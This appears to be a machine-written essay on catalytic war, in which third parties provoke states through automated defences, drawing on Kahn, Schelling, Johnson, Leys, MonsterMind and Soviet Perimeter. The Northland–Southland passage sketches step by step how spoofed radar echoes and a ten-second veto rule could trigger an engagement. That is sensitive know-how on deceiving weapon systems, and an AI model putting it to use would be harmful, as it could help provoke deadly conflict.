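# Automated Military Responses as Targets for Third-Party Provocation

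## Catalytic war, automated responses and how one could set off the other

A catalytic war is a war between two parties that a third party deliberately sets off. The third party, called the catalyst, may be a state or an armed group. It usually makes one side, called the framed party, appear to have attacked the other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out of it unchanged.

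An automated response is a use of force triggered by sensor data and preset rules, with either no new human decision or only a brief chance to veto. Many armed forces rely on such responses because missiles and shells arrive faster than people can confer. A third party trying to provoke a government has to persuade its leaders that an attack has happened, but to provoke an automated defence it may only need to produce the right sensor data. Whether this difference makes catalytic war more likely is disputed, and few writers have addressed the question directly, so much of what follows relies on related evidence and inference.

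### The Cold War idea and why analysts doubted it

Around 1960 strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might start an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, discussed this idea, known as catalytic war, in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. He listed five ways a war could begin, roughly in order of likelihood, and put catalytic war last. In the usual scenario, a power ranked third or lower gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn doubted this for two reasons. The risk to the triggering power was so great that he found it hard to believe any government would accept it. More important, he expected both superpowers to adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them", which would make a third party's task much harder, though not impossible. He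 took more seriously the possibility that a desperate country would see a wider war as its only rescue. For example, India might try to draw the United States into a war it was losing to China.

The reasoning behind the second doubt came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that decisions, not accidents, cause war. A government whose forces can survive a first strike can take a few minutes to check the origin of an accident or of a third party's "mischief", and its adversary, knowing this, can wait too. A third party trying to start a war therefore had to deceive national leaders who had other sources of information and a strong motive to consult them. Kobe (1962) soon devoted an article to the subject, *A theory of catalytic war*. No catalytic nuclear war ever occurred.

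Schelling's and Kahn's doubts about catalytic war depended on countries being slow to respond. Schelling thought that a country under pressure to act at once would be in terrible difficulty after a false alarm, and Kahn made an exception for any side careless enough to install a quick-reacting system that nobody could recall. *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revived the idea on similar grounds. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson wrote that a third party's interference would be most dangerous when communications are compromised, arsenals are on high alert, there is little time to decide, and leaders have already delegated launch authority. Johnson supports the argument with fictional scenarios, which show how such a war could start but not how likely one is.

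Those writers had nuclear war in mind. Conventional air defences and artillery are designed to react quickly, and a third party that provokes them faces less danger at first, because the opening shot is a shell or an interceptor rather than a nuclear weapon. Both of Kahn's reasons for doubt therefore seem weaker at the conventional level. However, a conventional clash gives both governments more time to stop.

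### Three kinds of automated response

Air defence is the most automated of the three. A radar detects objects in the sky, a computer works out which are threats, and a battery fires interceptors at them. The main reason to automate is speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a 2020 legal study by Leys, points out that a warship relying on a sailor to aim at each incoming missile could be lost if enough missiles came at once. The study also gives the standard cautionary example, in which American Patriot batteries mistook friendly jets for hostile targets in Iraq in 2003.

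Counterbattery fire is fire aimed at enemy guns or launchers. A radar tracks part of a shell's arc, a computer traces the arc back to the point where the shell was fired, and friendly guns fire at that point. Often a standing order to return fire, rather than the gun itself, makes the response automatic. Under such an order, soldiers still load and fire the guns, but nobody decides each time whether to fire.

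In pre-delegated retaliation, leaders authorize lower commanders or a system in advance to retaliate under stated conditions. By Leys's account, the Soviet submarine B-59 carried nuclear torpedoes and had prior authority to use them without direct permission from Moscow. It came close to doing so on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, and some crew members believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe the ship was under attack and refused his consent, which under Soviet procedure prevented a launch.

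The extreme case of an automated response is the Doomsday Machine, a device Kahn imagined in his Daedalus essay. A computer would set it off based on evidence from sensors, and it would destroy the world's population. Kahn granted that it might deter better than any alternative, but he rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and no one would have a chance to intervene.

### Degrees of human involvement

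A person may approve each shot, have a chance to veto a shot that the system will otherwise take, or have no part in the decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses "supervised autonomy" for systems that act on their own while a human watches, and "full autonomy" for those that run for a time with no one watching. Here, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human approval once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radar emissions and dives onto their source, fits this definition.

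Autonomy of this kind does not require advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the systems that Horowitz and colleagues discuss run on prewritten if-then rules, and armed forces have used such systems for decades. They are often more reliable than people in predictable settings, but they often perform poorly in novel ones because they can only follow the rules they have. A catalyst's task is to make a situation that the rule-writers did not foresee look like one that the rules cover.

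The three degrees are less distinct in practice. A veto does little good if the operator has a few seconds and one screen, and even less under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A gun crew under a standing return-fire rule has people at every station, but none of them may be free to ask who fired the first shell. A human presence matters when that person has time, a second source of information and the authority to hold fire.

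### From a signal to a war

Leys imagines a missile-defence battery near a disputed border that misidentifies a rival's routine air patrol as an incoming missile. Suppose Northland and Southland dispute a mountain ridge, and Northland keeps such a battery there. Every morning a Southland aircraft patrols its own side of the border. An armed group wants the two countries to go to war.

The sequence starts with a signal, meaning any energy that reaches the sensor. The group uses a transmitter on a hillside to send the radar false echoes. This is spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or network false signals that it processes as real. The battery's computer links the echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity. The group has timed the echoes so that the track begins close to the real patrol aircraft and then bends across the border, as if the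 aircraft had launched something at the battery.

The computer then classifies the track. It compares the track's speed, height and heading with stored categories, checks for a friendly identification signal, finds none, and labels the object a hostile missile. A catalyst with other skills might have interfered at this step instead of on the hillside, for example by corrupting the flight data that the computer consults.

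The system then applies a rule that Northland's commanders wrote weeks earlier. When the battery is on alert, it engages any hostile missile that crosses the line unless the operator objects within ten seconds. The group cannot easily change that rule, but it may be able to learn it, and it can choose which day to act. A small raid on a border post the evening before has put the battery on alert. The operator sees a track that looks exactly like the ones in training and lets the engagement go ahead.

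An interceptor fired at an object that does not exist hits nothing, so Southland would have no deaths to avenge. The catalyst therefore needs a real target within the interceptor's reach. A cruder spoof without one would have led only to a wasted missile and an inquiry. In this case, the interceptor's own seeker finds the patrol aircraft while searching for a target, and the interceptor destroys it over Southland's territory, killing two people.

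The last step is the reply from Southland, the framed party. Southland's radar recordings show that its aircraft never crossed the line, while Northland's show an attack. Each government can truthfully report what its instruments registered, and each has grounds to think the other is lying. The catalyst can act at this point too, for instance by releasing a forged video of Northland's officers ordering the shooting. One of Johnson's scenarios for the Modern War Institute centers on such a forgery, a fake recording of commanders plotting a first strike.

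But this step differs from the earlier ones because Southland's leaders have hours or days and can ask questions, so Schelling's point about decisions fully applies to them. Automation covers the middle of the sequence, from track to engagement. The catalyst can use it to cause an incident, but two governments still have to turn that incident into a war. The exception is an automatic reply. If Southland's artillery has orders to shell any battery that fires across the line, a second exchange follows before anyone in either capital has looked at a recording.

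The usual terms for escalation do not fit this case well. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend because of a malfunction, human error or weak control of its forces, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing that it has crossed an adversary's red line. Northland's shot looks like an accident to Northland, but a third party planned it and will have studied the safeguards meant to prevent it.

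### Four kinds of trigger

Discussions of the subject often run together four events that call for different remedies.

A false alarm of an attack is accidental if nobody caused it deliberately. Leys recounts that in the mid-1950s an American early-warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch. Kahn assumed that radars would produce such alarms from time to time, and thought this was why commanders needed forces that could wait for confirmation.

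A deliberate spoof may look the same on the operator's screen as a false alarm caused by birds or weather, since neither involves an attack. But a catalyst can send the signal when tension is highest, shape it to fit the response rule, and try again if it fails. Even a defence that almost never reacts to birds or weather may therefore react to a spoof.

A state may also correctly detect an attack but blame the wrong party, an error called misidentification. Suppose the armed group, instead of using its transmitter, secretly crosses the ridge and fires rockets at Northland from Southland's territory. Northland's radar accurately traces the rockets to the launch site but cannot identify who fired them. In cyberspace, a third party can deceive both sides at once, as in another of Johnson's scenarios, where a non-state group attacks two rival states so that each blames the other.

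Finally, an attacker may carry out a real attack to draw a known response, and may not care who learns of it. Leys, citing the military scholars Eitan Shamir and Eado Hecht, writes that in the 2014 Gaza conflict Hamas fired rockets from sites such as schools and hospitals "to provoke retaliatory fire". Such a case has only two parties. It would become catalytic if the return fire were likely to hit someone else, such as a neighbouring state's troops, and the attacker wanted that state in the war. Better sensors reduce false alarms and should defeat some spoofs, but they do little about this kind of provocation, because the sensor has detected a real attack and the response rule has worked as intended.

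### Where opinion divides

One view is that automation helps a third party provoke a war, because satisfying a known rule is easier than persuading a government. Another, which draws on Schelling's work on automatic commitment, is that retaliation nobody can call off deters the attack that would trigger it. A third is that machines reject false triggers more consistently than people do, because they apply the same tests every time and do not tire or panic.

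## The case that automated responses make provocation easier

After an apparent attack, ministers usually want to know who would gain from it, whether it fits what they know of the other side's plans, and whether satellites, intercepted messages or a call to the other government support the apparent explanation. A catalyst has to get past most of these checks, or rush the ministers so badly that they skip them, but if the response is automated, the catalyst only has to satisfy the rule that triggers it.

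That is the core of the argument that automation makes provocation easier. Different writers have supplied parts of it, usually while arguing about something else.

### What a catalyst gains from a fixed rule

A catalyst may have to imitate very little to provoke an automated weapon such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar emissions. Leys imagines Hamas placing a targeting radar on top of a school so that a Harpy attacks the building. The drone would correctly trace real emissions, but these carry no information about what is underneath the radar or why someone put it there. An officer with a street map might ask why there was a radar on a school, but might also miss this if hurried.

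Leys calls this spoofing and treats it as closely related to the false alarm caused by geese, except that "an adversary or third party" feeds the false positive to the weapon. Leys mentions third parties only briefly, and the school example has only two sides, since Hamas and Israel are already enemies. The trick would become catalytic if an armed group put the radar in a country that Israel was not fighting, inside the area a Harpy was searching. Opportunities to do this would be limited because Israeli forces would first have to send a drone there.

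A rule is also easier to learn than a leader's intentions. Manufacturers advertise what their weapons home in on, several countries may buy the same equipment, and people who live near a border can watch what makes a battery react. Leaders change their minds, get replaced and sometimes do not know what they would do in a crisis.

Because a rule gives the same response to the same input, a catalyst can also rehearse by varying a false signal slightly each time and watching for a reaction, such as jets taking off or a second radar switching on. If each variation independently has a one-in-twenty chance of setting off a response, twenty attempts give about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A government would be harder to test this way, because discovering one hoax would make it more suspicious of the next.

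However, the calculation overstates the catalyst's chances, because it assumes that failed attempts have no consequences and go unnoticed. Defence systems record what they detect, and a run of odd tracks in the same place would give an alert staff a reason to change the rule. Rehearsing in peacetime may also teach the catalyst less than it seems to, because many systems have stricter settings then. The catalyst might learn how to get a track labelled hostile without learning whether the battery would fire at it during a crisis.

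The remaining advantage for a catalyst is speed. If the response comes within seconds, the government has no time to discover the trick, so the deception only has to hold up for those seconds. Leys also raises the possibility that two opposing automated systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene. Two pricing programs on Amazon once drove the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million this way. Leys knew of no military equivalent in 2020, but if one were possible, a catalyst would only have to provoke the first reaction.

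Speed and delegation are also likely to increase at the moments a third party would choose for a provocation. Leys cites Paul Scharre, who helped write the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre expects countries that normally avoid such weapons to be more willing to deploy them in a crisis, because they put fewer soldiers at risk. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that a nuclear state that fears a disarming attack may automate more of its launch process, raise its alert level or pre-delegate more authority to field commanders. After months of stirring up tension between two states, a third party might therefore find their defences easier to trigger than at the start.

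Leys still argues that autonomous weapons could help prevent unintended escalation if they followed the right rules, including one that would sometimes require a weapon to take the first hit. The spoofing passage describes a hazard that such rules would have to address.

### Automatic retaliation for a disguised attack

Edward Snowden, the former US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor who leaked the agency's secret documents to journalists in 2013, comes closest to stating the whole thesis. He objected to MonsterMind, a planned program for automatic retaliation against cyberattacks, which he described in a 2014 interview with *Wired*. The Christian Science Monitor's news report on the interview, *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, explains that the software would constantly search internet traffic for patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack, and could then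 retaliate with no human involvement.

Snowden worried about automated responses because attackers often route their attacks through other countries. He said someone in China could be "making it appear that one of these attacks is originating in Russia", and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The attacker in China would be the catalyst, Russia would be the framed party, and the United States would have retaliated without any American official deciding to do so.

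This example has every element of the thesis except a motive, since Snowden does not say why the attacker would pose as Russian. Most attackers who disguise their location presumably want to avoid getting caught, and a war between two other countries would be a side effect. But automatic retaliation would hit the same hospital whether the attacker wanted a war or only wanted to hide. The danger is therefore broader than catalytic war, and an attacker who did want to start a war could pass for an ordinary criminal.

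SecurityWeek reported that a leaked document showed the NSA developing MonsterMind, and that *Wired* had reviewed some of the leaked material. The *Wired* report described the program as "in the works", and the NSA declined to comment on the specifics. This is reasonable evidence that the agency planned such a system, but not that the system ever retaliated against anyone.

An attacker can disguise the source of an attack more easily in cyberspace than with a missile or a shell. Counterbattery radar at least finds the right launch site, but an internet attack may come from a computer whose owner doesn't know someone else is using it. The Monitor's report quotes a 2010 finding by a US House technology subcommittee that tracing every interaction on a network would be impractical and probably unconstitutional. A program that fires at the apparent source therefore relies on the information that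 the attacker can most easily falsify.

*Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), a commentary on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that a decision to use force requires someone to weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit, and that an automatic reply removes the chance to do so. The reply might then set off another, which could also be automatic. The commentary also questions whether anyone needed automatic retaliation. MonsterMind was supposed to block incoming attacks, and once it had blocked one, a person could take time to decide whether to strike back.

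The second point separates this case from air defence. A warship may sink if it delays its response while people deliberate, but a network that has already stopped an attack loses much less by waiting. Automatic retaliation in cyberspace therefore has a weak military justification and is unusually easy to trigger. The title's comparison with a Doomsday Machine is exaggerated, since MonsterMind would have attacked computers, not destroyed the world. The comparison does highlight one oddity, which is that attackers who have never heard of a secret retaliation system can trigger it even though it cannot deter them.

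Lawyers have raised a related concern without starting from the possibility of deception. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* contrasts planned offensive operations with automatic "hack-backs", which strike computers in another state in response to an attack. Planners of an offensive operation generally know its expected effects in advance and can design it to be lawful. Hack-back software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments itself, with a risk of escalation if it made mistakes. On this section's argument, part of the reason for the difference is that planners choose the target of an offensive operation, while whoever launches an attack can influence the target of the hack-back.

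### Taking over the weapon instead of fooling it

A third party might also take control of a weapon directly rather than work through its sensors. Horowitz and colleagues discuss this as catalytic escalation, and they explain the motive more explicitly than Leys does. A state that sees tension rising between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries may expect to benefit from turning them on each other. If the two are already fighting a limited conventional war, the third party could hack one side's autonomous system and use it against a target that both sides had so far spared, such as the other's strategic forces.

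Heavy fighting would help to conceal the hacker. The state under attack would have little time to work out who had redirected the weapon or why, and would be more likely to hit back. Horowitz and colleagues add that unfamiliarity with autonomous systems would make the problem worse. An officer who has seen many crewed aircraft stray off course has some idea of what an honest mistake looks like, but few officers have comparable experience with autonomous weapons that attack the wrong target.

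This scenario supports the broad claim that autonomous weapons give third parties new opportunities. It gives much weaker support to the narrower claim that triggering a response rule is easier than provoking a government, because a hacker who controls the weapon does not need to learn its rule or imitate a threat. The hacker's difficulty is gaining access, which depends on the security of the system's software and communications. The scenario also begins during a war, so the third party widens a conflict rather than starting one.

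Horowitz and colleagues treat the nuclear version of this scenario, in which a third party hijacks an uncrewed nuclear launch platform, as a less likely worst case. They note that nobody on board could disable the platform after a break-in. Cutting its communications would close some routes for an intruder, but its owners could then no longer recall it. Horowitz and colleagues do not conclude that automation is bad for stability overall. Automated processing of surveillance data could give leaders a clearer picture and more time, which would make them harder for a third party to fool.

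### Deceived people and deceived machines

Johnson's 2021 article makes the most sustained recent case that catalytic war deserves attention. Johnson argues that for a terrorist group or another third party, provoking two nuclear-armed states into a confrontation is becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a radioactive "dirty bomb". But the article supports the thesis less than a quick reading suggests, because much of the reasoning concerns human psychology, specifically how people jump to conclusions when they are under pressure and have too much information. The fictional scenarios in the shorter Modern War Institute version mostly follow the same pattern.

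In the scenario where a non-state group makes two rival states blame each other for a cyber operation, one state strikes first because it becomes convinced that the other is about to attack. A government decides to strike, and Johnson expects it to decide badly because leaders in a crisis assume the worst and do not investigate carefully enough.

In another scenario, under a heading about cyberterrorism against a nuclear early-warning system, a third party spreads false information through social media and public mapping platforms rather than radar. It floods them with faked satellite images that appear to show one state moving its mobile missile launchers. The other state cannot tell whether the images are genuine. Its military presses for action, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. Johnson allows that software for detecting fakes might instead expose the images, or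 that the accused state might give private assurances that nothing had moved.

Those alternative endings are probably Johnson's best argument for the thesis, although Johnson does not present them that way. Both depend on a person still deciding whether to respond. If the second state had connected its missiles directly to an assessment of the images, a warning about fakes or a diplomat's telephone call would have come too late.

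In the scenario that comes closest to deceiving a machine, a forged video shows commanders plotting a first strike. Hackers hired by a state plant it in a rival's AI-assisted system for collecting and analysing intelligence, and the rival then attacks. The system passes on the forgery and perhaps lends it credibility, but it does not fire anything by itself. In Johnson's view, automation mainly makes people easier to mislead, through automation bias and shorter deadlines, which is a different claim from the one about rules.

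More recent work puts more emphasis on machines that misinterpret events without being deceived. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), a policy note for a Dutch-sponsored international commission on military AI, describes two hypothetical conflicts over Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's AI-enabled command system interprets the collision as a provocation and recommends countermeasures, Taiwan's coastal missile batteries deploy automatically in response, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, an American warship's AI system mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance drone swarm for an imminent attack and destroys several drones.

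Neither story involves a third party. A catalyst could presumably arrange a collision at sea, which would require a boat rather than a team of hackers, but this is an inference from a fictional scenario. The 48 hours is the author's choice, not an estimate.

Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". This was a mistake, not a provocation, and people decided to prepare the interception, so it was not an automated response in the sense used here. But military personnel apparently moved towards using force because of a chatbot's wrong answer, and a third party who could deliberately cause such an answer might be able to provoke a similar response. It is unknown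 how easily anyone could do that with the chatbot involved.

### Would a skilled catalyst bother?

A third party that can feed convincing false tracks to a modern air-defence network has considerable technical skill, and it may have easier ways to start a fight. It could assassinate an official, bomb a market and leave evidence pointing across the border, or forge a document. These methods are old and do not depend on the target's software. If they are easier and at least as effective, automation has not made provocation easier for that third party.

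Johnson gives a good example of how little effort it can take to deceive a government. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear-armed state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was false. The story had drawn a thinly veiled nuclear threat from a serving minister without its writer touching any military system. The episode suggests that it is much easier to provoke a government into a verbal response than into using force.

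Governments, too, can make the more serious mistake of retaliating against the wrong state. In *Scenario 21*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, one state attacks another and leaves a trail to a third, which the victim then retaliates against. With automatic retaliation, the deception would not have to survive an investigation, but the exercise treats it as plausible that it could.

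Johnson concedes that attacking the satellites and radars that give warning of a nuclear strike would probably be beyond opportunistic and less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to lower that barrier. Some systems' sensors are much harder to deceive than others.

The objection is weaker where an outsider can trigger the response with little skill and ordinary equipment. Putting a radar transmitter on a roof takes little expertise in electronic warfare. Criminals routinely route attacks through computers in other countries. A rocket fired from someone else's territory will draw fire onto that territory if the rule is to shoot at the launch point. An armed group that could never penetrate an air-defence network might manage any of these.

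A catalyst can also create a more lasting grievance by provoking an automated response than by planting evidence. If evidence planted after a bombing implicates a country that did nothing, a competent investigation may dispel the victims' government's grievance against it. In a provoked engagement, the grievance of the party fired on is partly true, because the other state really did fire. In the school example, Leys notes a legal difference as well: rockets launched from the school might strengthen Israel's claim to be acting in self-defence, whereas a radar that tricks a Harpy leaves Israel having fired the first shot. Even if investigators later expose the trick, Israel's weapon will still have caused the deaths.

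That advantage may not last. The state that fired can check its own records, admit the mistake and offer compensation, which an innocent country accused of a bombing cannot do. The provocation fails to start a wider conflict if the engagement ends in an apology, but whether the framed party accepts one depends on what happens after the first shot.

On balance, the objection applies most to a sophisticated state spoofing another state's advanced defences, because such a state has many other options and a lot to lose if someone traces the signal. The objection applies least to an armed group near a contested border that has rockets, a grievance and a good idea of how the other side's guns will respond.

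## The case that automatic retaliation deters attack

Supporters of automatic retaliation value its predictability because an enemy has less to gain from attacking if it knows that retaliation will follow, whatever the victim's leaders want at the time. The same predictability helps a third party that wants to provoke retaliation.

### Giving up the choice

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the country that made them. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that the United States would launch missiles at Russia if Russia attacked France. A launch would have exposed American cities to a missile attack in return, and Soviet leaders might well have expected a president to decide against it.

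Schelling's remedy was to remove the opportunity to reconsider retaliating. A commander who burns the bridge behind his troops cannot retreat, so the enemy has to plan for a fight even if the commander would rather run. The enemy then has the last chance to avoid a clash. The equivalent for a nuclear power is to be in a position where "we cannot fail to react as we said we would". If Soviet leaders believed that the United States was in such a position, they would take little comfort in knowing that Americans would suffer too.

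Besides using a machine, a government can make retaliation more automatic by delegating the decision to military officers. During the 1964 presidential campaign, some Americans wanted to let theatre commanders or even more junior officers use nuclear weapons on their own authority. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. Some French commentators went further and proposed a law that would put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control.

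Schelling attached two conditions, that the enemy understand what would follow from breaking the rule and that it have control over itself. Catalytic war does not meet the second condition, because the attack comes from someone the deterred government does not command.

On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. A supporter could say that this gave Moscow an excellent reason to control the missiles tightly. But it would also have held Moscow responsible for a launch it had not ordered. Schelling thought that just announcing the policy made it somewhat more likely that a single nuclear explosion in the hemisphere would lead to full-scale war.

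In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays can work, but he doubted that a government that has to look responsible could keep them up. He wanted American deterrence to rest on something better than guesses about a president's temper.

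### The little black box

In *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a more extreme device, a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and with a probability that he has told the Russians, the box sets off total war. It keeps running until they meet his demands, and he can do nothing to stop it.

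The box works by chance because its owner would die too. Nobody would willingly start a process certain to end in mutual destruction, but someone might start one with a small risk if the other side could end it quickly by giving in. The pressure to give in comes from the accumulating risk. Elsewhere in the chapter Schelling uses a risk of 1 percent a week. At that rate the chance that war has begun after *n* weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year.

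The box is therefore meant to compel an enemy to do something, whereas a retaliation device does nothing until an attack comes. Later writers have blurred this distinction; Johnson (2023), for example, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, treats the box as an automatic launch device that responds to an adversary's actions. Some of Schelling's reasoning still applies to retaliation devices. He suggests in a footnote that a more automatic mechanism may be less risky, because the enemy has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve. Similarly, an enemy facing automatic retaliation has no reason to probe for a hesitant president. Johnson presents this argument but replies that a device nobody could stop would be more exposed to spoofing and to false-flag operations, in which an attacker poses as someone else.

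A passage in the same chapter bears on third parties, although Schelling did not write it with them in mind. He writes that if a government badly misjudges how well its enemy controls his own "agents, allies, or commanders", a moderate risk of war may still deter the actions the enemy does control. A response that was certain to follow would presumably deter those actions too, but it would also guarantee a war if one of the uncontrolled agents acted.

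### Why Kahn rejected his own machine

Kahn's Doomsday Machine is the most extreme form of automatic retaliation. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an *Air Force Magazine* reprint of an excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and sit thousands of feet underground. Its computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, it would seem the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack.

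He then tried to extend it to lesser offences with what he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and a computer would monitor world events and trigger the end of the world if the Soviets broke the code. But the Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to have a Doomsday Machine.

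As Wohlstetter (2010) records in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writing on nuclear strategy, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first four. It would have cost about a fifth of the $50 billion that Schelling gave for a year of American defence spending. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it. He also rejected replacing the computer with human operators, since no country would pay billions to give a few individuals that much power over everyone else. He had once worried that some colonel would formally request a machine, but he found that everyone rejected the idea. He believed most decision-makers would rather surrender or live with a large risk of surprise attack than build one.

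Kahn's computer counts explosions but does not identify who caused them. A third party with five bombs could have set it off. Kahn did not raise this objection in the excerpt, and few countries could have carried out such an attack in 1960, but the objection follows from the design.

### What Eisenhower delegated

No government is known to have built a Doomsday Machine, but American presidents did give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Declassified documents show much of what the presidents allowed.

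The American military's advance authority to use nuclear weapons began with air defence. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament against Soviet bombers, because anti-aircraft weapons of the time were inaccurate and a nuclear blast would make up for a near miss. The panel also wanted the military to have advance authority to fire, because there might not be time to reach the president between detecting a bomber and having to shoot at it. Eisenhower signed an authorization in April 1956. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a document collection from a research institute in Washington, air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal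 by 1961.

The authorization was meant to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, described it to *U.S. News and World Report* the following year. The president had already approved the use of any available weapon against a hostile aircraft, Partridge said, although he and his staff would probably be on the telephone to people "when the thing went off". The interview drew little notice until the *New York Times* cited it in October 1958. The Pentagon then issued more precise rules against discussing the authorization in public.

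Eisenhower also approved broader instructions for other kinds of attack (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if Soviet or Chinese forces attacked the United States or a major American force abroad and there was no time, or no way, to get a decision from the president. The attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear. The authority lasted only until a commander could communicate with the president or a successor, and Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume authority "through accident or misinformation".

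A 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, shows how much of the American nuclear response was automatic. The National Security Archive describes the use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers as "almost automatic". Commanders could act without consultation against targets high in the atmosphere or on the high seas, such as a submarine about to launch missiles. Otherwise they had to make every effort to reach the president. If Soviet strategic forces struck the United States and the president could not be reached, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to order an attack on the Soviet Union. If the fighting involved only American forces overseas, commanders could strike the forces attacking them but could not automatically extend the war to Soviet territory.

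These arrangements are poor evidence that automatic retaliation deters, because the government tried hard to keep them secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the broader instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. President Johnson denied in 1964 that any such authority existed, and Burr dates what may be the earliest published reference to 1983. Soviet leaders may have suspected something, particularly after General Partridge's interview, but a rule that the government concealed and denied can't have been meant mainly to deter them. It was meant to ensure that American forces could respond. The arrangements also weren't fully automatic, since a person still had to judge whether the conditions applied.

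On 26 October 1962, four days after Kennedy's speech on the Cuban Missile Crisis, General John Gerhart of the North American Air Defense Command complained that the rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional explosives. He reminded the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons and that most of his Nike-Hercules missile batteries had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction and would allow nuclear weapons only if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack.

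This condition was a good safeguard against a third party, whether or not the Joint Chiefs saw it as one. A single bomber from Cuba would not by itself have met it, whoever sent the plane and for whatever reason. The president publicly promised a full response to a single missile, but his military chiefs privately asked for corroboration before using nuclear weapons against a raid. The two positions did not strictly contradict each other, because missiles and bombers came under different policies, but the private one was much harder for a provocateur to exploit.

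### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest known equivalent of Kahn's machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues piece together how it reportedly worked. Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions by measuring light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If the system detected an explosion, it would check its communications with the General Staff, the military's high command. If no order to halt came within about 15 minutes to an hour, it would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. The officers would launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

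Leaders still had to activate the system, and the duty officers still had to carry out the launch. The machinery bypassed everyone between them.

Most of this rests on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, many from the early 1990s, and on journalism that drew on similar sources. Some said that the Soviet Union had studied and possibly developed a dead hand system but had never put it into service. Others said that the system was active, without making clear how much of it was automatic. Those who denied that it was in service may have meant a fully automatic version with no duty officers. The existence of some such programme seems well supported, but the activation sequence is much less certain than its detailed description suggests.

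The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which suggests that the system was not meant to deter an American attack. The former officers say it was for the benefit of Soviet leaders, who feared a surprise attack that would kill them before they could order a reply. Faced with an ambiguous warning, these leaders would have felt pressure to launch at once or lose the ability to launch. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the warning was real.

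### Whether a delegated response calms a crisis

A decapitating strike aims to kill a country's leaders or cut off their communications. Delegated retaliation could make such a strike less likely in two ways. First, an enemy who knows that the missiles will be launched anyway gains little by killing the people who command them. Second, the country's own leaders, knowing the same thing, have less reason to act on a doubtful warning, even if the enemy doesn't know about the arrangement.

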